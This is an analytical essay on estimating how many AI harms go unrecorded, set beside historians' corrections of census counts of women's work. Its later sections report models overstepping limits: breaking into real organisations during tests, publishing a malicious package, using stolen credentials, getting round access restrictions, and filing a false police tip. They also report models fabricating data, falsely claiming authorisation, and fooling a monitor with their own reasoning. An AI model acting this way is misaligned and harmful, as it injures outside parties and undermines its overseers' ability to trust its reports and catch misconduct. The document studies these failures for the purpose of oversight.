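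Liability can also push companies to investigate possible dangers. A court may hold a company responsible for a danger that it should have known about, even if it did not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints draw on whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers. A company with no record of investigating such warnings would have a weak defence.

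The Raines' case supports the argument that lawsuits reveal hidden records. Without it, outsiders would probably know nothing of Adam's chats, and OpenAI would have had no reason to describe them in a public filing. But ChatGPT stores conversations automatically, so no employee had to decide to record a harm. A lawsuit can't reveal an analysis that an engineer decided not to write.

McGregor's argument therefore applies to the recording filter, while the case for litigation applies mainly to disclosure, and both could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with no fear of lawsuits writes up 50 of every 100 harms and publishes one. Under the threat of lawsuits it writes up only 20, but discovery and trials make five of those public. The public then learns about five times as many harms, but the company's engineers have less than half as many reports to learn from. Nobody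 has measured either effect, so which matters more in practice is unknown.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements "in a way that does not increase corporate liabilities". This might well make products safer, but it could also make the records harder to obtain, because American courts generally protect communications between a company and its lawyers when the purpose is legal advice. The protection doesn't extend to the underlying facts, but a plaintiff who can't see the analysis has to reconstruct it from the raw logs, if they still exist. The advice, if widely followed, would do little for the shared collection that McGregor hoped to build.

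Aviation, his model for reporting failures without fear of blame, offers a better compromise. Families of people killed in American air crashes can and do sue airlines, but US law bars them from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the crashes, as evidence in suits for damages. Investigators can therefore publish a frank account of the cause without deciding the lawsuit, and plaintiffs can still get the airline's records through discovery.

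A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis in an incident report while leaving the transcripts and internal messages open to discovery. The rule would need a public body with the power to investigate, because a company that wrote its own protected report could fill it with anything it wanted to hide. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because he thinks harm to users is politically harder to record. If they take that advice, families will probably have to keep relying on the courts for some time.

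## Estimating how much is missing

Lawsuits, complaints and news reports can add cases to the record, but finding more cases doesn't show how many are still missing. A record's under-recording is the difference between the number of harms that happened and the number that appear in it. Economic historians have measured a similar gap in records of women's work, using methods that depend on knowing why the work is missing.

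### Why the census missed women's work

In 1850, American census takers asked only men and boys over 15 for their occupation. They began asking women in 1860. From 1870 they had to record a woman who looked after her own family as "keeping house", a category that officials left out of the published occupation totals. In 1878 the Association for the Advancement of Women complained to Congress that the census failed to count more than twelve million American women as workers, according to *Women's Work and Women's Households* (Folbre and Abel, 1989).

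The census left out housework because officials chose not to count it as work, but it also missed women who earned money. Many census takers assumed that women had no job and never asked, as officials admitted in 1870. Some families preferred not to mention a wife's earnings, because respectable married women were expected to stay at home. The form also allowed only one occupation per person, so a woman who kept house and took in lodgers would probably call herself a housewife.

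The census office changed some of the occupations that women reported. Between 1910 and 1940, clerks had instructions to question unusual occupations for women but not for men. The 1940 returns included a few women machinists, locomotive engineers and blacksmiths. Alba Edwards, who ran the occupation statistics, decided that these must be mistakes and reclassified many of them.

The recorded share of women with an occupation changed with the census instructions. In 1910 the instructions required census takers never to assume that a woman had no occupation, and to count women who worked regularly on a family farm without wages. The share jumped. Officials treated the jump as an anomaly and dropped the farm instruction in 1920, and the share fell again. When the statistician A. J. Jaffe argued in 1956 that the 1910 count was the most reliable of the early ones, colleagues in government rejected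 the idea.

The Women's Bureau, a new branch of the Department of Labor, ran a more direct test in Passaic, New Jersey, and published the results in 1922. Its investigators went back to people the census had covered and asked about particular kinds of work, such as taking in boarders. Their estimate of women's participation in the labour force was 25 per cent higher than the census figure.

### Goldin's corrections for 1890

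The economist Claudia Goldin (1986) could not interview the women of 1890, so in *The Female Labor Force and American Economic Growth, 1890–1980* she corrected the census one kind of work at a time, using other records from the period or slightly later.

She began with boarding houses. In Philadelphia in 1880, 14 per cent of white households had boarders, but the census recorded a female boarding-house keeper in fewer than 1 per cent of dwellings. A government survey of industrial families around 1890 showed that about 16 per cent of married couples had income from boarders. After food costs, this income came to about $140 a year, or 47 per cent of what a woman could expect to earn working full-time.

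Goldin then estimated that 46 per cent of the keepers worked enough to be counted under the modern definition, which requires about 15 hours a week from a home worker. Forty-six per cent of 16 per cent is about 7.4, so the correction adds about 7.4 percentage points to the 4.0 per cent of married white women in cities whom the census had recorded as working. The national correction is much smaller, because only 17 per cent of dwellings were in cities of 25,000 or more. She made no correction for boarding in the countryside, since she had no idea how common it was.

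For factories, Goldin compared two official counts. The population census of 1890 listed 1,027,242 women and girls in manufacturing, while a separate census of manufacturers listed only 839,952. But the manufacturers' census had skipped many small clothing and hat shops. Without those trades, the population census counted 424,565 and the manufacturers' census counted 545,758. Goldin trusted the population census for clothing and the manufacturers' census for the rest, which added 121,193 women to the population census total.

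| Correction for married women, 1890 | Percentage points added | How Goldin obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding-house keepers | 1.0 to 2.7 | Survey of industrial families, applied to cities |
| Unpaid work on cotton farms | 1.3 | Extra workers counted in 1910, each treated as 31 per cent of a worker |
| Unpaid work on other farms | 5.4 | Farm wives' time diaries from the late 1920s |
| Factory workers | 0 | Missing women treated as unmarried or widowed |
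| Total | 7.7 to 9.4 | |

More than half of the total comes from the estimate for farms outside the cotton states, which is also the weakest. The diaries, mostly from western farms, showed wives doing nine or ten hours of unpaid farm work a week. Goldin assumed that little had changed in thirty years. Since a labourer worked about 50 hours a week, she counted each wife as a fifth of a worker. She calls this kind of adjustment an educated guess and warns against adding it to the official figures without further thought.

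Her later work nevertheless changed the accepted history. She won the Nobel prize in economics in 2023. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2023) gives her corrected rate for white married women in 1890 as 12.5 per cent, five times the official 2.5 per cent. Her correction raises the rate for all women from 19 to 26 per cent.

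The corrected 1890 rate for married women is about the same as the 1940 rate, so a large increase over those fifty years disappears. But the two rates may not be fully comparable. The modern definition excludes anyone who does only ten hours a week of unpaid work for the family, so those farm wives would not have counted in 1940. If the later correction also treats each of them as a fifth of a worker, it measures 1890 by a broader definition than 1940. Even so, a series can rise for decades mainly because the people compiling it began to count what was already there.

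For an earlier period, Goldin used widows to learn about wives. She took the women listed as heads of household in Philadelphia's 1796 directory and traced them back through earlier directories. Many had taken over a dead husband's business, and some were listed as shoemakers, ironmongers or tinplate workers. A widow could hardly have run such a business without learning something about it while her husband was alive. Her entry is therefore good evidence of the work she did as a wife, which the directories didn't list.

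### Counting work that witnesses mentioned in passing

A census corrected in this way still starts from a list of occupations. Whittle and Hailwood, in *The Gender Division of Labour in Early Modern England*, started from tasks instead. They searched testimony, confessions and coroners' reports from five counties in south-west England between 1500 and 1700, and recorded what people said someone had been doing when something happened. In a dispute over tithes, for example, a servant, Margaret Parsons, said she had helped plough a seven-acre field in 1551.

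The method is modelled on a modern survey in which a researcher visits people at random moments and notes what they are doing. Whittle and Hailwood collected 4,300 tasks. They included unpaid work, such as cooking and childcare, if a household could have paid somebody else to do it. They left out the crimes themselves, which would have far outnumbered everything else.

The kinds of cases the courts heard still affected the results. Thirteen per cent of the tasks involved sheep, partly because people in the region kept sheep and partly because the courts heard cases of sheep theft. Whittle and Hailwood therefore marked each task as integral to the case, related to it or incidental. Buying a sheep that later proved to be stolen was integral, while doing the laundry in a case about a marriage contract was incidental. Commerce made up 51 per cent of the integral tasks but only 19 per cent of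 the incidental ones. Using only the related and incidental tasks gives a better picture of how people divided their time.

Women performed 29.3 per cent of the recorded tasks and made up only 26.5 per cent of the witnesses. Witnesses mostly described work done by their own sex. Men reported 91 per cent of the men's tasks, and women reported 69 per cent of the women's. Some of the women's work was therefore missing because the courts had heard from fewer women than men.

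Whittle and Hailwood adjusted for this in two ways. The first counts each woman's testimony about 2.7 times, so that women's testimony as a whole has the same weight as men's. This raises women's share of the work to 44 per cent. The share is still below half because women were more likely to mention men's work than men were to mention women's.

The second method multiplies every task performed by a woman by 2.41, which makes women's share of the total exactly 50 per cent. Whittle and Hailwood assume this share, based on modern surveys in which women work at least as many hours as men and on farming manuals of the time that describe a housewife's work as endless. Given that assumption, the method can estimate how much women contributed to each kind of work.

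| Type of work | Women's share, raw | Adjusted for witnesses | Assuming women did half of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 19.8% | 31.8% | 37.3% |
| Crafts and construction | 24.4% | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| Commerce | 29.7% | 44.5% | 50.5% |
| Care work | 61.3% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Housework | 73.4% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| All work | 29.3% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

On any of these figures, women took part in every main area of the economy. A widely used history of British economic growth had assumed, from the 1851 census, that women supplied only about 30 per cent of the days worked. Whittle (2024), in *Putting women back into the early modern economy*, uses a larger collection of just under 10,000 tasks and puts women's contribution at 44 per cent.

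Multiplying has limits. A five-minute errand and a day's ploughing each count as one task, and the method assumes that the missing work resembles the recorded work. Whittle and Hailwood found 37 people mowing with a scythe, all of them men, so multiplying the count for women still gives zero. That zero is probably accurate, since other historians also report that only men used scythes. But Jiao and colleagues found no incidents of children becoming desensitised to violence, and it would be a mistake to estimate the true number by multiplying that zero.

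Researchers could weight AI incidents in the same way, for example by language. English-language reports dominate the AIID, so each report in another language would count many times over. But those few reports may not be typical. With enough weight, the fake election videos that Atherton found in the Kosovo press would represent much of the harm outside the English-speaking world. Whittle and Hailwood had a much better basis for a multiplier, because their 505 women witnesses described all sorts of work.

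### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable sample when they tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people in distress. They narrowed the question to the number of conversations each year in which an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them.

They first looked for a lower bound on the true number. The AIID had two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides. They then built, in three steps, a separate estimate from usage figures.

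The first step was to estimate how many Americans use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and roughly 18 per cent of them were in the United States. Dividing the number of American ChatGPT users by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic gives about 34 million American weekly users for all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

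The second step was to find how many of them talk about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week worldwide, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues applied the percentage to all American chatbot users. For January 2024, 0.15 per cent of 34 million users is 51,000 a week. The weekly figures add up to about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

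Finally, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many of these conversations went badly. Based on OpenAI's tests, they assumed that 60 per cent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
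| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The last row shows harm per exposure, which fell to 1.7/3, or 0.57, of its earlier level when calculated from the rounded changes. Mengesha and colleagues print this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, which would mean that harm per conversation had risen by three quarters. But their answer of 0.55 and their conclusion that the average conversation became safer are both consistent with a fall.

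The database's under-reporting rate can't be calculated by dividing the two incidents by the 2.4 million conversations, because the units differ. The incidents are deaths, while most of the conversations presumably did not lead to a death, and one person may have had hundreds of them. Calculating the rate would require a total in the same unit as the incidents, such as the number of suicides to which a chatbot contributed, and nobody has that figure.

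The matches for 2025 show how easily the units get mixed up. The language model that read the database counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in only 12 entries. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's announcement of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users were not necessarily harmed by a chatbot. The supposed lower bound also isn't independent of the main estimate, since both use OpenAI's announcement.

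### How much to trust the estimate

The 0.15 per cent is a share of users, and Mengesha and colleagues assume each of those users had one relevant conversation a week. They acknowledge that some have several, which would make the estimate too low, and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted twice, which would make it too high. The percentage also covers only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out others who seek support about suicidal thoughts. It comes from one company in late 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every chatbot from January 2024.

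Rare events are also hard to count by machine. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 in every million users write about suicidal plans, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It will flag about 1,500 people per million, or 0.15 per cent, when the true figure is 0.10 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

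The error rates are a bigger weakness. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Mengesha and colleagues apply them to ordinary traffic. OpenAI also counts any response that doesn't fully meet its guidelines as undesired, even if it doesn't encourage self-harm. For both reasons, the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

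The trend might still be right if the tests exaggerate by the same factor throughout. The later figures give this some support. OpenAI reports that its October update cut undesired responses about suicide by an estimated 65 per cent in real use, close to the 60 per cent fall (from 20 to 8 per cent) that Mengesha and colleagues assume. The comparison with the older model, GPT-4o, is less reassuring. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply a fall of 87 per cent, from 60 to 8, but the clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found a fall of only 52 per cent.

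This difference matters a good deal by the end of the period. On Mengesha and colleagues' figures, there were about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 (60 per cent of 51,000) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (8 per cent of 364,500). The yearly totals rose, but the weekly number had fallen back to about where it began, despite seven times as many users. If the rate instead fell by the clinicians' 52 per cent, from the same 60 per cent start, the December figure would be about 105,000 a week. A regulator would want to know which figure is right, but the available data can't settle it.

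Mengesha and colleagues try to allow for such errors. As a rough guess, they assume that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5, then draw random values within those ranges. In 59 per cent of the draws, use grew while harm per conversation fell. In 10 per cent both grew, and the rest were inconclusive.

Their estimate for self-driving vehicles is much firmer, because American companies have to report certain crashes to the government, whereas chatbots have no comparable figures. The reports include 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles driven, but not the number of crashes. The estimated rate fell from roughly nine crashes per million miles to roughly five, and it fell in 91 per cent of the draws.

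### What two lists can reveal about a third

Goldin compared the totals of two censuses. If researchers can also match the individual cases on two lists, they can estimate how many cases are on neither. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate the number of patients, and biologists use it to estimate the number of fish. The biologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

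Call the number of cases on the first list n₁, the number on the second n₂ and the number on both m. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one list has 100 harms, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list contains 40 of the 80 harms on the second, or half. If it also contains half of all harms, the total is twice its length, and the formula gives 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The two lists together contain 140 different harms, so another 60 are on neither.

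The important assumption is that being on one list doesn't change a harm's chance of being on the other. The AIID and the AIM violate this assumption because they probably draw on many of the same news stories.

Suppose newspapers have reported 200 harms, 100 in front-page stories and 100 in obscure ones. The AIID includes 90 of the prominent harms and 10 of the obscure ones, and the AIM includes 72 and 8. The lists again have 100 and 80 entries, but if their selections are independent within each group, they will share about 66, nearly all of them prominent. Because the overlap is so large, the formula gives about 121 harms rather than 200, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

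Harms that newspapers never report are a separate problem. Suppose there were 1,000 harms, newspapers reported 200 of them, and the two databases drew from those 200 independently. Their lists could have 100 and 80 entries with 40 in common, as in the first example, and the formula would again give 200. This would be a correct estimate of the harms in the news, but the other 800 could not have reached either list, and no one could tell from the numbers that they existed.

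Matching mistakes have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. The AIM sometimes splits one event into several entries, and the two databases may describe an event so differently that nobody notices it is the same one. If researchers recognised only 30 of the 40 shared harms in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to about 267. These mistakes could therefore hide the effect of shared sources, and the result might look reasonable by luck.

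With few cases, the estimate depends heavily on how many appear in both databases. Mengesha and colleagues report six individual self-harm cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in the AIM, but not how many were the same. If all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, the formula gives a total of six, and if only one was, it gives 18. Either total would estimate only the cases that journalists could have reported, not harms in millions of private conversations.

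Researchers would do better with lists that have different origins, such as press reports and complaints to a regulator. These wouldn't be fully independent either, since a person who complains may also call a journalist. Other pairs of lists overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This would happen with lists of settlements and news stories if families who settle confidentially stop talking to the press. A third list can help researchers detect such patterns, but they can't count harms that had no chance of appearing on any list, however many lists they use.

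### Asking people directly

A prevalence survey avoids this problem by starting with people instead of reported harms. Researchers ask everyone in a sample of a population whether something has happened to them, then work out the share who say yes. The sample includes people who never told anybody, and the number of people asked gives the exposure.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend such surveys for private harms and for very common ones, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. The AIID has a single entry for the Westfield high school, but a survey of students would count each victim separately, including those whose schools never made the news.

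Suppose researchers ask a random sample of 2,000 American teenagers, and 60 of them, or 3 per cent, report that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. (These figures are invented.) The usual margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably be between 2.25 and 3.75 per cent. In a population of 20 million teenagers, that is between 450,000 and 750,000 victims. Even the lower figure would be far larger than the number of incidents in any incident database.

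The margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled, and the wording of the question could affect the estimate more. The investigators in Passaic found more working women by asking about boarders than the census takers had by asking about occupations. Similarly, a girl might answer no if asked whether she was "a victim of deepfake abuse", but yes if asked whether anyone had used an app to make a fake nude picture of her. The question also has to specify a period. Asking whether this has "ever" happened gives a larger number than asking whether it happened "in the past year", but only the second can show whether the harm is becoming more common.

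Researchers should also distinguish victims from people who know one. In a school with 1,000 students and 30 victims, 3 per cent are victims, but perhaps every student knows at least one of them. If asked "Has this happened to anyone you know?", 100 per cent of students could then answer yes. The question is useful for measuring how many students are aware of the problem, but journalists could easily misreport the result as the number of victims.

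Small changes in wording also affect surveys of how people use chatbots. In one survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, but only 12 per cent used them specifically for emotional support. In another, 35 per cent of American adults under 50 used AI tools every week for mental health support. The age groups differ, so the figures don't conflict. But all three measure use rather than harm, and a researcher who picked the wrong one as a measure of exposure could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

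False answers are especially dangerous when the true number is small. If 1 per cent of the teenagers who had never been deepfaked ticked yes by mistake or as a joke, they would make up about a third of the 3 per cent who said yes in the invented survey. Researchers can reduce this error by asking a follow-up question about what happened. Some victims will also answer no, because they are ashamed or because a parent is in the room. The two errors may not cancel out.

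Surveys can count only the harms that respondents know about. A girl who doesn't know that someone made a fake picture of her will honestly say that no one has, so even a perfect survey would miss her case.

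## Searching developers' logs after the event

Even when the victim of a fake picture doesn't know about it, the app that made the picture may have kept a record. A log is the stored record of what an AI system received, produced and did, and the log of one session or run is called a transcript. Software usually writes logs automatically, whether or not anyone notices a problem, so a developer can search them months later for harms that no victim, journalist or employee has reported. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this on a very large scale.

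### Three intrusions that nobody had reported

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day of the search, it had found three intrusions into real organisations.

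All three incidents began with an exercise called capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

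Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest runs dated from April, so an intrusion could have gone undetected for up to three months. Newspapers could not have reported these cases any sooner, since the victims didn't know about them. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* and the other news reports followed the company's announcement.

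The transcripts already existed, but until July Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three intrusions occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of those runs (a hypothetical figure), it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six.

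### The batch that the first search missed

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its transcripts because there were many of them and it wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The runs included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September.

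Anthropic had held the January transcript for seven months and found the set it belonged to only when it had to prepare its records for someone else. The records of women that field workers found in American repositories had likewise already been in the archives.

The public record is based on the disclosures, so it has the same omissions. The AIM's entry on the intrusions, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September. Its summary mentions three organisations and places the incidents between April and July. The January case came out eight days later, probably too late for the AIM to add it to the same entry.

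After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 per cent. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

The result is reassuring, but it applies only to the records the company searched. The ones it names come mainly from testing and training, and they cover "many", but not all, of its evaluations outside cybersecurity. The search therefore provides little evidence about customers' conversations with Claude.

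The four incidents also leave out one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. Comparing that rate, about one in five, with the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's runs would reveal very little about the models, because the two sets of runs gave them such different opportunities to cause harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in every run, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved several models, and in most of them Claude may never have got online.

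The result also depends on what the search looks for. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data during training. A transcript of that behaviour may contain no web addresses, so a scan for signs of internet access could easily miss it.

The credit-scoring case would need a different kind of search. An AI system that read the lender's files one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them. But anyone with access to the complete log could compare the average scores for different postcodes, and the pattern would probably be obvious. Once someone has thought of a question, developers' logs can be searched much faster than the historians' sources. Lucchesi's institute has to reread its old cases for every new question, while Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in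 two days.

### Checking the transcripts that the scan set aside

The first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts, and Claude never read them. To look for what such a scan missed, a developer could closely read a random sample of the transcripts it set aside.

Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 of these transcripts, chosen at random, and find no incidents. (This check is invented.) If a share p of the pile contains an incident, the chance that one randomly chosen transcript is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all 10,000 are clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

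(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 10,000.

Even a sample of 10,000 with no incidents would still be compatible with a rate as high as three in 10,000, or about 140,000 missed incidents in 472 million.

This figure is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But it shows how little a sample that sounds adequate can establish about a very large set of transcripts. To lower the bound to 100, reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts without finding anything, more than Claude read in the second stage of the real search.

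Sampling where incidents are most likely would be more efficient. If the reviewers drew their 10,000 transcripts from a set of 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found nothing, the ceiling for that set would be about 42 incidents. They could also sample the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude read, since Claude may have wrongly dismissed some of them. If they found nothing in 10,000 of those, the ceiling would be about 2,800.

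All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, the first ceiling doubles to about 280,000. No sample can cover transcripts that the company left out of the search or had already deleted.

### What a model's own account is worth

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the transcript includes this reasoning. It seems like the ideal source on why a model did something, because the model wrote it at the time, without an investigator questioning it.

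In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning as accurate. Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed this, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in what the model was disposed to do. This conclusion was also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, which had trained the models.

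By the end of August, Anthropic suspected that the models might have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. On 9 September it withdrew its July interpretation. Anthropic wrote that, in retrospect, it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several tests on Mythos 5 had changed the company's mind. In one, researchers showed each piece of output that the model had seen during the incident, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or in about 1 per cent of its actions.

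The gap between 79 and 1 per cent probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each piece was real, whereas the original model was working on a task and ignored the question in 27 per cent of cases. The original had also started from a false statement that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt what it saw. But it described 72 per cent of the pieces as part of the simulation, so the difference is still very large.

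The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to around 15 per cent by about the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, about 1,400 actions into the run. A historian would prefer the early answers, for much the same reason Ulrich gave weight to what Martha Ballard wrote in August, before the court case.

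The expected audience also affected the answers. When the researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but it is a reason to consider the expected audience of a model's statements, as we would for the Wilmot sisters' letters.

The model's statements also had surprisingly little to do with its actions. When researchers added evidence at one point in the run that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went ahead in about 45 per cent of the replays with or without that evidence. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated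 way to publish the package in 22 per cent of the replays.

Direct questions could lead a model to admit wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the matching name, said in 75 per cent of its answers that it was authorised to do so. When researchers asked who exactly had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had no permission. The second question was leading, so the answers show that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but not that it had done so during the attack. Its reasoning questioned the authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

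Historians have long read testimony with this kind of caution, as Davis did with the pardon letters. The explanation the models give most often, "this is a simulation", may come from their training. Anthropic trains them largely in simulated environments, where that explanation is usually true, and suspects that this may make them more likely to reach the same conclusion when they are uncertain, but it has not found a definite cause.

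The comparison with human witnesses is limited, though. Thomas Manny presumably knew why he had killed his wife, whatever he told the notary, but it isn't clear that a model has a belief apart from the text it produces. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what having one would mean. They also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools gave signs that it was real. But these translations can include invented details, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive.

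Researchers can run a model's episode again, which historians cannot do with past events. The most encouraging detail in the July report was that the research model had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, and the replays used simulated responses from the systems it was attacking. But the good outcome in the original transcript was probably lucky. A transcript records one of the many ways a run could have gone, so a single example of good or bad behaviour is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

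A model's account of its actions can also mislead the software that searches the logs. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The search of 9.2 million transcripts also used Claude to read them, so it could have had the same weakness. It did find the Mythos 5 case and the other three known cases again, but four cases are a small test. In a careful search, the reader would judge the actions before seeing the model's explanations.

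### A false tip in two archives

One harm that Anthropic found later had left a record outside the company's own logs. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an automated test in which it made up and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

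The police already had the tip when Anthropic told them about it in October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they searched the website's records and found it marked as spam. Like Jane Franklin's belongings, it had been kept under the wrong heading, and nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

A careful reader might have noticed a problem with the tip, because the page gave no description for anyone to match, but she would probably have suspected a crank. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, and she could not have learned from the police records that the writer was an AI system. Only the developer's log could show that, and Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, ten weeks after the event.

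Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups this case with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic did not name any of the organisations involved.

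The September search found no other cases as severe as the four intrusions. The October report is consistent with that result, because Anthropic considers the later cases significantly less severe, but it shows that there were other cases to find.

Severity also depends on who judges it. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, which is fair for a tip that went into a spam folder. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The spam filter might have let the tip through, and a detective could then have spent time on it or mentioned it to a relative of the victim. In incident databases' terms, the tip was at least a near miss.

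### Tens of thousands of episodes

OpenAI also searched its records. The six incidents it disclosed on 16 September include models uploading files to public websites without asking the user, and a model searching for other people's leaked passwords for online services, then fabricating earnings data when that didn't work. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, almost a year before the public heard about it.

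The company also announced a faster procedure, under which any employee can now report a suspected case. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Fried and Sabin add that complex cases involving other organisations will take longer. The deadlines should help with the disclosure filter but can't help with the detection filter, because they start only after somebody has noticed something.

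Ten days later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said it could still grow much larger. By comparison, the entire AIM had just under 20,000 entries in early December.

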